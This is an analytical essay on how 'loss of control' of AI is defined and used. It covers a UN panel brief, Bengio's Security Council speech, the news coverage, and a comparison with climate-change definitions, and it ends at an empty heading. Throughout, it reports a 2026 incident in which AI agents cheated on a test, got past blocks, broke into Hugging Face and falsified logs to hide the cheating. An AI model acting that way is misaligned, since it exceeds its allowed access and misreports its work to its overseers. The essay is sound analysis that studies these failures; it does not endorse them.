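The brief passes the test questions. It uses both the broad and narrow senses of "loss of control", in at least one sentence without making clear which one applies, but it states the step between them and leaves the probability open.

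### The press release

The press release includes the definition and both disclaimers, but its claims are stronger than the brief's in several ways.

The first is in a quotation from Bengio, who said that researchers had long warned about three conditions for losing control of AI, and that all three were present this summer. In his account, the agent has a misaligned goal, is capable of pursuing it and works in an environment that lets it do so. The International AI Safety Report had listed almost the same conditions in February, but for loss of control in the narrow sense. Its second condition was that the AI has the abilities needed for a permanent loss of control, whereas Bengio's is the capability to pursue the misaligned goal. In July that goal was to fool a scorer, which takes far less ability than surviving a worldwide effort to shut the agent down. All three conditions for loss of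 control in the broad sense were present, and it happened, but the second condition for the narrow sense was missing. A reader who knew the February list would probably not notice that.

The panel also writes that stopping the incident does not guarantee that people can keep agents under control "today", whereas the web page makes this point only about more capable agents. The claim about today is true in the broad sense of loss of control, as the July incident showed, but in the narrow sense it would be a startling claim for a UN panel to make.

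Nearly every newspaper used the panel's line that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". The panel offers this as a restatement, "in simple terms", of its previous sentence, which says the incident "leaves open" whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. But the restatement is a different and much stronger claim, because it turns an open question about the future into a collapse that is already under way.

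The press release also omits a smaller qualification. In the brief, the panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. The press release describes agents that adopt their own goals and "knowingly violate safety instructions".

The panel is exaggerating rather than equivocating. It states its bridging claim in the release, and the document that contains the unravelling line also includes its refusal to predict severe loss of control. The exaggeration is more about how well safeguards work than about what "loss of control" means.

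### Bengio at the Security Council

On 23 September, the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council that "uncontrolled AI agents" had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). This is loss of control in the broad sense, and it is a fair account of what happened in July. He later named three global threats: catastrophic misuse (for instance by terrorists), concentration of power, and "loss of control of AI". He did not define the last term, but it sounds like the narrow sense when listed beside the other two threats in a speech to the Security Council.

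Between the two passages, Bengio said that many independent experts had validated the behaviour he described, and continued: "The dangers are real and imminent." If he meant more break-ins like July's, this was justified. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI that other companies and researchers have disclosed. If he meant permanent loss of control, neither the evidence he had just cited nor the brief shows that it is imminent, and his own panel had declined to estimate the timing two days earlier. He did add that the future "remains uncertain and debated", which keeps part of the brief's caution.

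He used both senses, and he seems to have used evidence for one to support the other. On the third question, he offered something like a bridging claim, that companies are racing to make these systems more powerful and so amplify the risks. That explains why matters might get worse, but not how an agent that cheats in a test becomes one that nobody can stop. The charge of equivocation is stronger here than against the brief or the press release, but it still isn't proved, because "dangers" could mean either kind, and he may have meant both.

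Bengio's statements that year weren't a motte-and-bailey either, though a critic could point to the narrow definition in February, the broad one on 21 September and his talk of a grave threat two days later. Nobody had pressed him to retreat, and he didn't choose either definition alone, because the two documents came from large groups with different members. He is also entitled to speak for himself, and he didn't present the word "imminent" as a finding of the panel.

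In the same speech, Bengio asked governments to agree on a common definition of AI incidents, but he did not specify which sense of "loss of control" he meant. A brief clarification would have been consistent with his request.

### What the news reports changed

Journalists had both the press release and the brief, and they were writing after a week of public argument about extinction. Their reports differ considerably in what they included. The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026) included the panel's refusal to predict severe loss of control. *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted the press release accurately but left out that refusal and the panel's definition. The UN's own news service changed the meaning most, in a report republished by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger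 safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

| Subject | The panel's wording | The news report's wording |
|---|---|---|
| What loss of control is | Humans "cannot reliably" direct, constrain or stop a system | Fears that humans "will one day no longer be able to" do so (Global Issues) |
| Whether today's safeguards will last | The incident "leaves open" whether they will work | They "will soon become obsolete" (Wright) |
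| What gives no assurance of control | Having stopped the incident | The incident itself (Global Issues) |
| What should happen next | Options from other industries, with no recommendations | The panel "called for" protected channels for whistleblowers and emergency measures (Wright) |
| Where the "unravelling" line appeared | The press release | The panel's report (The News International) |

UN News presented the panel's definition as a fear about the future, although the definition fitted something that had happened in July. It also dropped "reliably", which turned an occasional failure into a complete and apparently lasting one. These changes replaced the broad sense of loss of control with the narrow one, so readers of the article couldn't have known that the event it covered already met the panel's definition.

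Wright's change made the panel sound more certain than it was. The panel had asked whether safeguards would hold, and he reported that it expected them to fail. But unlike Xinhua, he also quoted the brief's sentence about uncertain probability, so his readers got a better idea of the panel's doubts.

UN News reported in its headline and first sentence that the panel was calling for better safeguards. The closest statement in the press release is a remark by one member, Qinghua Lu, that "we need to adapt existing safeguards", but the panel as a whole had avoided recommendations.

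These reporters dropped qualifications, but they did not equivocate, since they were summarising other people's arguments and drew few conclusions of their own. The panel had made the qualifications easier to lose by writing a quotable line that was stronger than its finding. Not every change was alarmist. UN News made the danger sound larger but also more distant by moving loss of control to "one day".

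### Corporate failure or misalignment

The most direct criticism of the brief came on 6 October from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, who argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of the model. They say the system didn't malfunction, because harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing its norms weakly. They object to phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is the service the agents misused) because these shift blame from the company to its software. They also think existing liability law gives governments grounds to act without relying on contested claims about catastrophe.

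Their charge is about causes and who should pay. They put "loss of control" in quotation marks and call the risk abstract, but they don't accuse the panel of using the term in two senses.

The charge is partly right about causes. Several of the facts OpenAI disclosed are about management. Its staff saw warning signs in May, it ran the tests without monitors it used elsewhere, and it restarted the tests after a security incident it hadn't understood. The panel accepts some of this, since it describes overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson.

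The two explanations compete less than Tucker and colleagues suggest. OpenAI intended its agents to work alone and offline, and they did neither, which is misalignment whatever the cause. A fixed goal with harmful shortcuts is a good description of how misalignment arises. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post that predates the brief, calls the incident a "textbook-perfect" case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. A driver who falls asleep on the motorway has lost control of the car even though it's entirely his fault, and saying he lost control doesn't excuse him.

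Tucker and colleagues also overstate what the panel concluded. They write that it adopted the premise that the incident was a sign of "uncontrollable agentic AI". The panel wrote only that having stopped this incident doesn't assure reliable control over such agents, and it refused to predict severe loss of control. Their criticism therefore fits a stronger claim than the one the panel made.

When an agent writes that an action is "arguably unauthorized" and then takes it, the panel is inclined to conclude that the agent recognised a safety conflict. Tucker and colleagues' best point is that such text can't establish intent, because it reflects what is plausible given the training data and the input. If they are right, "knowingly" in the press release is an overstatement. The bridging claim still holds, though, because it depends only on behaviour, and a system that falsifies its logs is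 harder to supervise whether or not it does so knowingly.

Tucker and colleagues disagree with the panel about remedies, but less than their title implies. The panel discusses civil liability as an established way to make those responsible bear the costs, then raises difficulties with proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one company. Tucker and colleagues want liability to be the main remedy and regard alignment as a technical fix. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and only later as the result of misaligned strategies. The later diagnosis may well be correct, but it also sounds less like negligence, which gives OpenAI a reason to prefer the emphasis on alignment.

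### The charge nobody quite made

No critic appears to have directly accused the panel of defining loss of control broadly and then arguing about the narrow kind, but two made similar accusations, each with a different argument.

In July, two months before the brief, Salvaggio (2026) did accuse the panel of "definitional drift" in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, but over the word "AI". He objected that the panel's preliminary report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train it. His charge is about a definition, though his underlying complaint resembles Tucker's.

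In November, Nguyen and colleagues criticised AI companies and the framing of official investigations, claiming that there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". They weren't writing about the panel's brief. Their claim is right if "controlled" means stopped for good, because OpenAI stopped the agents. But if it means reliably constrained, their own timeline counts against them, because it shows hundreds of agents breaking into Hugging Face within a week of OpenAI's partial fixes on 5 and 6 July.

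They could answer that OpenAI never used the controls it had, so the incident doesn't show whether those controls would have worked. That is a good answer, and it exposes a gap in the panel's definition. "Cannot reliably constrain" might describe a company that has tried everything, or one that could have contained its agents with tools it already owned but didn't bother to. An investigator deciding whether OpenAI was negligent would need to know which. So would anyone using the July incident as evidence about future agents, since carelessness is much easier to fix than inability.

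Advance's *My AI agent attacked your company*, published before the brief, calls the claim that AI went out of control "both true and misleading", because the agent crossed its creators' boundaries but never stopped pursuing the objective they had set. Under the panel's definition, crossing those boundaries is enough to count as loss of control.

The panel doesn't seem to have answered its critics in print. It published the brief as an advance unedited version and promised to post updates on the same page, but at the end of September the page still listed only the version from the 21st.

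## How climate assessments handled two definitions of climate change

Since the 1990s, climate scientists have worked with two definitions of "climate change", a mismatch much like the one between the UN panel's and the International AI Safety Report's definitions of AI loss of control. One definition comes from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty governments agreed in 1992. The other comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a separate body that governments rely on for the science.

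Article 1 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* defines climate change as only the change, beyond natural variability, that is attributed to "human activity that alters the composition of the global atmosphere". *Annex I*, the glossary of the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report, defines it more broadly, as any change in the climate's average state or variability that lasts for an extended period, typically decades or longer. The cause can be people, the sun, volcanoes or the climate's own internal processes.

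The treaty's definition is therefore the narrower one. If the sun brightened and warmed the planet for fifty years, that would be climate change in the IPCC's sense but not in the treaty's.

### One finding, two meanings

The IPCC finished its second assessment in December 1995. The treaty's secretariat summarised it for delegates in *The Science of Climate Change* (1996), which lists two findings under separate headings. One is that "climate has changed over the past century", with warming of about 0.3 to 0.6°C since the late 19th century. The other is that "the balance of evidence" suggests a discernible human influence, though the signal was still emerging from natural variability.

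The first finding was a measurement under the IPCC's definition, but under the treaty's definition the same words meant that people had changed the climate, which scientists had concluded only tentatively. They had been even less sure in 1990, when the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* said that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more.

John Zillman, who took part in the IPCC's work, warned in 1997 that the inconsistency "cannot help but lead to confusion in the public mind". The secretariat had already told delegates that the distinction was important, but added that in many instances the two uses would amount to the same thing, particularly in projections for the next century. That was reasonable for projections, but the public argument was largely about whether people had already changed the climate, and on that question the two uses differed.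 One paragraph before pointing out the distinction, the secretariat itself slipped by mentioning "human and natural factors in driving climate change", although natural factors can't drive climate change under the treaty's definition.

The two definitions now lead to nearly the same figure for global warming as a whole. The best estimates are that 2016–2025 was 1.26°C warmer than 1850–1900 and that people caused 1.24°C of that warming. The difference between them still matters when deciding whether a particular flood or species' decline counts as an effect of climate change.

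### Pielke's argument

Roger Pielke Jr. (2005), in *Misdefining 'climate change'*, argued that the treaty's definition had contributed to gridlock in climate policy. Pielke, then a professor of environmental studies at the University of Colorado, describes an exercise he gives his students. They imagine a world with the same warming and damage as ours, but caused by a slightly stronger sun. One student always says that this world would need no new policy because the change is natural. Another then points out that people on the coast would still want wind-resistant houses and hurricane insurance.

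Pielke thinks the treaty repeats the first student's mistake. Its funding for adaptation (measures that reduce the harm from climate) depends on separating human-caused damage from the rest. Suppose floods cost a poor district $10 million a year, and scientists attribute $1 million of that to human-caused change. Under the rule he describes, the Global Environment Facility, which finances projects under the treaty, could pay for only a tenth of a $5 million embankment. The district would have to find the other $4.5 million, after a costly calculation of how to split the bill.

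The definition also affects how economists count benefits. If they assume the climate would not have changed without greenhouse gases, they treat the embankment purely as a cost of emissions and leave out the protection it gives against ordinary floods. Pielke had made this point a year earlier in "What Is Climate Change?", published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He says one IPCC report listed both costs and benefits for cutting emissions but only costs for adaptation.

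He also argues that the treaty politicizes science. Its goal is to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, so each side wants research that supports its view of the danger. In 2003, while Russia was deciding whether to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, an agreement under the treaty to cut emissions, some Russian scientists said that warming would let the country grow more grain and potatoes. Campaigners for ratification prepared a report on how warming would harm Russia.

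Most of this is an objection to the narrow definition rather than to the mismatch between the two definitions. If the IPCC had adopted the treaty's wording in 1995, Zillman's confusion would have gone away, but the district would still have been $4.5 million short. The mismatch did cause trouble inside the IPCC. According to Pielke, its working group on science used the broad definition, the group on cutting emissions used the treaty's narrow one, and the group on impacts and adaptation used both.

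It is harder to show that the definition caused the gridlock. Pielke doesn't try to explain why the two bodies chose different definitions, but he mentions that a focus on greenhouse gases places the problem within energy policy. If negotiators wanted that, the definition just recorded a decision they had already made. He also quotes India's ambassador to the United States, who said that ending poverty was far more urgent than controlling emissions, an objection that rewording Article 1 would not have resolved.

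Pielke's claim that the treaty gives no formal basis for action without attribution is also too strong as an account of what happened. Governments signed the treaty in 1992 on the basis of a forecast, when the IPCC still expected unequivocal detection to take years.

He is also slightly unfair to the secretariat. He writes that in 1996 it saw no significant difference between the definitions, and he quotes its remark that the two uses would often be the same in effect, but he leaves out that the same paragraph begins by calling the distinction important.

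### Replies and a later version

Nobody seems to have directly answered Pielke's 2005 argument about definitions, but critics did respond to his views on adaptation. ThinkProgress argued that those views would undercut efforts to avoid catastrophic change. Grist's *Adaptation redux* accepted that population growth, poor land use and other social forces explain most of the damage from severe weather, but predicted that warming's share would grow. Both replies are about what governments should spend money on, and neither defends Article 1.

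In an exchange in the journal *Nature Climate Change*, the biologist Camille Parmesan and her co-authors complained that the IPCC's demand for ever more detailed attribution gave in to contrarians who always want more proof. Pielke (2011) replied in *Challenging convention* that the UN climate treaty was to blame for this demand, because under its definition there is no climate change until scientists attribute it to people.

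Two other letters defended attribution. Brander and three colleagues wrote that it makes predictions more credible and stops climate change from becoming "a convenient scapegoat for other human pressures". Stocker, Qin and colleagues, writing for the IPCC's working group on science, said that whether people caused a change is among the questions the public asks most often, and that planners need the answer. These letters were replies to Parmesan, but they weaken Pielke's explanation because, if they are right, scientists would have studied causes whatever the treaty said.

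Pielke's remedy had also changed. In 2005 he wanted to rebuild the treaty around the IPCC's broad definition, but in 2011 he proposed that it should openly target the release of long-lived greenhouse gases, not climate change as such. The later proposal is simpler, because negotiators who name the gases don't need to agree on what climate change is.

Pielke (2025), in *The Bad Science and Bad Policy at the Heart of the Climate Movement*, renews the charge with evidence about air pollution. Sulphur dioxide from burning fuel cools the planet, so cleaning it up exposes warming it had hidden. He quotes one climate scientist who attributes two-thirds of the warming since 2001 to this clean-up. Pielke says the treaty's definition excludes such warming because it "explicitly means greenhouse gases".

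Article 1 limits the word "emissions" to greenhouse gases and their precursors, but its definition of climate change covers change attributed to any human activity that alters the composition of the atmosphere, including sulphur pollution. The focus on greenhouse gases comes from Article 2, which sets the treaty's objective, and Pielke has read that objective into the definition. His complaint about policy still holds, since governments that set a temperature target and control only greenhouse gases can miss the target for other reasons. He also calls the definition "scientifically inaccurate", but a definition adopted "for the purposes of this Convention" can be unhelpful without being inaccurate.

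### What the IPCC did

The IPCC kept its own definition and told readers that it differed from the treaty's. Its report on impacts (IPCC, 2007) did so in one sentence after the definition. In the 2023 glossary, a note directly below the entry for "climate change" quotes the treaty's wording in full and explains that the treaty separates human-caused change from natural variability.

Anyone can search the IPCC's *Glossary* online in six languages. It shows the latest definitions by default and lists older ones under "Past Terms", so a reader with an old report can check what a word meant at the time. A copy published by the German library TIB, *IPCC Glossary* (2026), contains 920 terms. The first publications of the IPCC's *Seventh Assessment Report* are due in 2027, so the definitions from the sixth assessment remain current.

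The working groups came to use different definitions because different teams write each report and chapter. *Interdisciplinary collaboration in the development of IPCC report glossaries* (Matthews, van Diemen and colleagues, 2020) describes software that the IPCC built so that its authors could agree on one definition for several reports. The editors don't force agreement where there is none, and their entry for "climate finance" begins by stating that no agreed definition exists. The paper also reports a convention, which works only in writing, for separating two uses of nearly the same phrase. "Loss and Damage" with capitals refers to the political debate under the treaty, and "losses and damages" without them refers to harm in general.

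The IPCC also made separate findings on whether the climate had changed and why. *IPCC 1995 Scientific Assessment Highlights* (1997), a compilation of passages from the second assessment, defines detection as showing that a change is "highly unusual in a statistical sense", without giving a reason for it, and attribution as establishing cause and effect. A shopkeeper may be sure that her sales have fallen by more than the usual seasonal swing without knowing whether the new supermarket is the cause. A more recent IPCC report, quoted in ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions*, keeps this division, but its definition of detection only requires showing that a system has changed.

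Because of this division, someone who doubted human influence in 1996 could accept the measured warming and dispute only the second finding. The IPCC couldn't present its confidence in the measurements as confidence about the cause, because the sentence about the cause had its own, weaker wording. Separating the findings protects against equivocation better than the glossary does, since it works even for readers who never check definitions.

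### What the glossary did not prevent

Two years after the IPCC noted the mismatch between the two definitions in 2007, a Financial Times editorial called it "a common mistake" to try to draw a clear distinction between man-made and natural climate change. Pielke (2009) pointed out that the UN climate treaty draws this distinction.

A better example comes from the US Senate. In January 2015, during a debate on an oil pipeline, senators voted 98–1 for an amendment stating that climate change is real and not a hoax (Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse, *Whitehouse Puts Republicans on Record about Climate Change for First Time*, 2015). James Inhofe, who rejected human-caused climate change, voted for it. "The climate is changing. The climate has always changed," he said, and added that the real hoax was the arrogant idea that people could change it.

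An amendment saying that human activity contributes to climate change then fell one vote short of the 60 it needed, according to Government Executive's *The Senate Officially Believes Climate Change Is Real* (2015). AIP's *On the Record* (2015) reports that another amendment, which said that human activity "significantly" contributes, got 50 votes to 49. Support thus fell from 98 votes for wording that covered change of any kind to 59 and then 50 for wording that named human activity as a cause.

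Inhofe didn't equivocate, because he said which sense he was voting for. His vote was consistent with the IPCC's definition, though not with its findings about the cause. But anyone who saw only the 98–1 result and took it as agreement that people were changing the climate would have been wrong about at least 39 of the senators who voted for it.

The IPCC's editors can't fairly be blamed for this. They can settle what a word means in their own reports, but "climate change" was ordinary English by 2015, and Whitehouse's amendment didn't define it. The later amendments showed what the senators disagreed about by including the cause in the wording, which a glossary couldn't have done.

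It is impossible to measure how much confusion the glossary prevented. The clearest improvement is inside the IPCC, where authors now have shared definitions. The IPCC can also point to the note if anyone accuses it of hiding the difference between the two definitions. But in 2025 Pielke wrote that "few people are aware" of the difference.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Scientists measure climate change continuously. They have reliable temperature records going back to 1850 and can compare the warming with what natural variability would produce. Nobody has observed loss of control in the narrow sense, so there is nothing yet to detect or attribute. Investigators can detect and attribute failures in the broad sense, such as the Hugging Face break-in, but any conclusion about a permanent loss of control is still a forecast.

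The narrow definitions also differ in what they exclude. The treaty excludes changes without a human cause, while the narrow sense of loss of control excludes failures that people can repair. Attribution suited the climate dispute because that dispute was about cause. Knowing what caused an AI failure may help predict whether the next one will be permanent, but it isn't enough to determine this.

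In climate policy, the treaty has the narrow definition, so Zillman worried that delegates would read more into the scientists' finding than the scientists meant. The positions are also reversed in AI, where the European Code has the broad definition and the International AI Safety Report has the narrow one. A European official could read the report's statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, apply the Code's definition, and be too calm because she wrongly concludes that people can reliably direct and stop every AI system now in use.

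Climate scientists also benefited from waiting, but researchers studying AI loss of control may not. In 1990 climate scientists could say what evidence they were waiting for and roughly how long it might take, and each further year of measurements made the human influence easier to see. If AI escaped control permanently, researchers would first clearly detect it when it was too late to prevent it.

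Some climate changes are also irreversible, and the IPCC's glossary defines the word more carefully than the AI assessments do. A change is irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. The AI assessments' phrases "no clear path to regaining control" and "extremely costly or impossible" don't specify a time scale, so two experts could agree that people would need thirty years to regain control of an AI system and still disagree about whether they had lost control in the narrow sense.

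## What the cases share, and how an assessment can fix its definition

The table applies four of the definitions to four kinds of event.

| Definition | Database deletion | Hugging Face incident | Gradual passive loss | Permanent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Covered |
| UN panel | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
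| EU Code | Unclear | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Apollo's strict degree | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |

No event gets the same result under all four definitions. Even for a permanent takeover, the usual example of loss of control in the narrow sense, the result under Apollo's definition is unclear.

Stix and colleagues describe the strict degree of loss of control in different ways. Their executive summary limits it to events "that result in humanity as a whole becoming extinct", while their first chapter gives extinction only as an example. They set its boundary at the point where humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense". A takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would cross that boundary but would not fit the summary's description.

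The deletion is an unclear case under the European Code because it fits the wording but falls far short of a systemic risk. The Hugging Face incident also did limited damage, but the Code is about risks, and this incident is better evidence of a large risk than the deletion is. Agents running on one of the most advanced models broke into another company, and Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. A strict reader of the Code might still mark the Hugging Face cell as unclear.

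Booth also reports that observers consider the incident the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario. Under the UN panel's definition it wasn't the first, because the database deletion and Amazon's outage came earlier. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition it wasn't loss of control. The observers are right only if the definition includes the break-in but excludes the deletion, as the European Code's roughly does if small events don't count.

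In three rows, it is unclear whether passive loss counts as loss of control. The Safety Report's definition would include a permanent passive loss, but the report's section on loss of control leaves passive loss out. Under the UN panel's definition, the answer depends on what "stop" means, because a ministry may be able to switch off its software at any time and still be unable to work without it. The European Code lists possible sources of the risk, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* quotes in full. They include misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking, but not people's over-reliance on a model that behaves well. However, the Code says only that the risks "may" come from these sources, so the list may not be complete.

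### Where the meaning changed

In several cases, the meaning of "loss of control" changed within a single text. The 2023 pause letter moved from unreliable control over a model to loss of control of civilization. The UN panel left out the word "severe" in a sentence that needed it, and the Safety Report's executive summary dropped the restriction to active loss. Stix and colleagues called deviation a degree of loss of control and then said it didn't count as loss of control. An editor could have corrected most of these quickly by searching for every use of the term. The pause letter is the exception because correcting it would have required an argument connecting the two senses.

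In other cases, the publicity changed the meaning. AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but Max Tegmark wrote only about extinction. UN News presented loss of control as a fear about the future, although the July incident already met the panel's definition. Authors can't entirely prevent such changes, but they can reduce them, because journalists often work from a summary or press release that the authors approved.

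The other mismatches arose because different authors chose different definitions. The European Code's drafters wanted companies to look for problems early, so a broad definition suited them. Writers assessing the worst outcomes had reason to choose a narrow one. The climate treaty and the IPCC differed in a similar way. None of these authors switched definitions, but a reader who takes a finding from one document and a definition from another switches without noticing. Neither document's editor can prevent that alone.

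### A drafting procedure

The IPCC's published account of how its authors agree on glossary entries is a useful guide to settling on a definition. But most of the trouble in the AI cases came later, when people summarised or compared findings. A consensus assessment could deal with both stages in eight steps.

1. Name each sense separately. In their 2026 glossary, Bengio and colleagues define control as "the ability to influence the behaviour of a system in a desired way". A reader who puts "loss of" in front of that gets the broad sense, but the same glossary defines a loss of control scenario in the narrow sense. An assessment could use "control failure" for the broad sense and "lasting loss of control" for the narrow one, and add "active" or "passive" where it matters. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) divides the narrow sense further, into cases where regaining control is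 extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. It notes that even the impossible cases won't always lead to extinction or catastrophe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* named the part it studied "loss of control from power-seeking AI". That is clear, but it is twice as long as "loss of control", and writers tend to shorten long names.

2. List borderline events as in or out. Experts can agree on a phrase and only discover that they understand it differently when something happens. In November 2025 Stix and colleagues noticed that "no clear path to regaining control" left it open whether a loss counted if people could reverse it at great cost. The Safety Report's next edition settled this by adding "extremely costly". A good test is a scenario they reviewed in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and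 ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, but recovery is slow. The list should also record whose control is in question, since OpenAI and Hugging Face were in different positions during the break-in. The cost is time, since experts may argue for weeks about a single event. Entries also need dates, because the facts can change, as they did when OpenAI revised its explanation of the break-in.

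3. Attach every finding and likelihood to a named sense. Without this, two experts who agree, like Ruth and Tom, can appear to differ by a factor of thirty. The UN panel's sentence about the uncertain probability of "loss of control events" needed it, and so did the verdict of "weakly plausible" in the review of power-seeking AI. That review had a precise name for what it studied but didn't use it in the verdict. The sense should also make clear whether a probability refers to a harm or to a danger that may pass. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* reports that some researchers regard losing control as a harm in itself, while others regard it as a hazardous state that may or may not lead to one. A 10% chance of losing control is a 10% chance of harm only on the first view. The cost is that writers would have to check the original question behind every forecast they quote. They would have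 to leave out some forecasts, or report them with awkward descriptions such as "extinction or permanent disempowerment".

4. State bridging claims as findings, with their own confidence. If an assessment describes laboratory tests and then human extinction, readers will supply a connection themselves, and they may supply a stronger one than the experts would accept. The UN panel did state its bridging claim, that the same mechanisms could cause worse failures in more capable agents. It would have been more useful with a rating of how good the evidence was. Such a rating has to be separate from the probability of the event. The IPCC uses separate terms for the two, and on its scale of probability "likely" means at least 66%. An honest rating will often be low, which gives critics an easy quotation and may make some contributors reluctant to sign. But if the experts have little confidence in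 the connection, policymakers need to know that.

5. Hold summaries and press releases to the same wording. More people read these than read the chapters. The Safety Report's executive summary shows what can go wrong, and the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house of the UK Parliament, shows that a summary can get it right. It wrote that experts disagree about when, if ever, "active loss of control" will become a significant risk, and so kept the word that the Safety Report's own summary had dropped. The UN panel's publicity needed another reading. Its press release prints most of one sentence by a panel member twice in the same quotation, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the brief two different titles on its web page. Checking costs perhaps a day, and the headline will probably be duller. It is harder to control what a chair says in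 an interview, but the panel can at least define its terms beside any quotation it publishes.

6. Log changes between editions. Bengio's foreword to the 2026 report announces two changes, more specific forecasts and a narrower scope, and a separate page lists the main developments since 2025. Neither mentions that the definition of loss of control had changed. In June 2026, four months after the new edition, Bollinger and colleagues were still quoting the 2025 wording as the report's definition. They would have found the same wording in the new glossary if they had checked there. The UN panel promises to list earlier versions of its brief below the current one, which lets readers compare them but doesn't tell them what changed. A log entry needs only the old wording, the new wording and an event that the change moves in or out. It takes minutes to write. The larger cost is to the assessment's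 reputation, since critics can use the log to accuse the experts of moving the goalposts.

7. Map the terms to those of laws and other reports. A European official who reads the Safety Report's findings with the Code's definition in mind will be wrongly reassured. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* argues for a framework that relates the many concepts of loss of control to one another, and Stix and colleagues have already collected material for one. They found that the 2025 Singapore Consensus used almost the same words as the 2025 Safety Report, while experts meeting in Shanghai that year added the condition "posing catastrophic and existential risks". They also found that other industries use the term differently. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity that somebody has gained unauthorized access to personal data. A map would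 help investigators too. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. But a map goes out of date whenever a legislature amends a law, and scientists aren't the right people to settle what a statute means, so some cells should remain unclear.

8. Have advocates and skeptics confirm that the assessment places their views fairly. This guards against straw men, and it also catches views that don't fit the categories. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN brief settles in "a presumed neutral position" between experts who find extinction plausible and those who dismiss it. They would act on liability law whatever the probability, so a scale from plausible to implausible leaves their view out. Having critics on the team isn't enough. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani were in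 the 2026 Safety Report's writing group, but their view that people can keep control if they work at it fits only loosely with those who find loss of control "implausible". Each person should confirm only the description of their own position, or the step becomes a veto over the findings. Even so, it could add weeks, and some critics will refuse to take part in an assessment they distrust.

Writers assessing in a hurry may not manage all eight. The UN panel published its brief about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. With that little time, it would be best to name the senses, attach each finding to one of them and check the press release, since the writers can do all three without negotiating with outsiders.

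### Rewriting a headline and a dismissal

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) is the press release that accompanied the UN brief. According to its full headline, the panel found that these factors came together in a "2026 incident".

This headline is wrong in both the broad and narrow senses of loss of control. By the release's own definition, which is the broad one, people had already lost control of the agents, so saying that the risk factors came together understates what happened. In the narrow sense the headline overstates it, because the agents hadn't shown that they could survive a determined effort to remove them. The headline also attributes the claim to the panel, but in the body of the release the three conditions appear only in a quotation from Bengio.

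Under the eight rules, the headline and the lines below it could read:

> **OpenAI lost control of AI agents in 2026 and later stopped them, UN panel finds**
>
> The incident was a control failure, not a lasting loss of control. As agents become more capable, the same causes could produce failures that are harder to notice and stop (medium confidence). The panel has not estimated how likely a lasting loss of control is, or when one might happen.

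The panel would have to agree that the incident belongs on its list of control failures, and then choose the confidence rating. Some members might object to listing it, because the panel called the incident a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control. The panel should settle that disagreement before publication rather than leave readers to guess the answer.

The new headline is more alarming than the old one in one respect, because it states that a company lost control. Naming the company also partly answers the complaint by Tucker and colleagues that the panel shifts blame from OpenAI to its software. The text under the headline is calmer than the original release, since it omits the claim that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling".

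The skeptical example comes from *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which quotes cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward on whether the agent had run amok. "No," Woodward says. "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He adds that the agent hadn't gone rogue and that its way out was basically to cheat.

Woodward was answering headlines that called the agent "rogue", which suggests rebellion or malice, and he is right that the incident shows neither. He spoke in July, long before OpenAI and outside researchers published their detailed findings. But a reader could easily take his answer to mean that nobody had lost control of anything. The agents did more than they were asked, since most of them already had their answers when they attacked Hugging Face.

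A version that keeps his point could read:

> The agents cheated on a test, using means that OpenAI had tried to block, which was a control failure. They didn't rebel, and nothing shows that they were malicious. The incident is only weak evidence that people could suffer a lasting loss of control, because OpenAI stopped the agents after it found out, and ordinary safeguards would probably have prevented most of the damage (medium confidence).

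The last sentence gives the skeptic a bridging claim too, a reason not to expect a permanent failure on the basis of this one. OpenAI's later tests with ChatGPT's instructions and software provide some support for it. Woodward didn't make this claim in his quoted remarks, so the writers would need to ask him whether he accepts it before attributing it to him.

The two rewritten statements agree on what happened in July, including that it wasn't a lasting loss of control. They differ over whether better safeguards will keep up as agents become more capable. Researchers can investigate that by giving stronger models the same tests with the same safeguards, but such tests couldn't have settled whether the agents had "gone rogue".

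### Objections to fixing a definition

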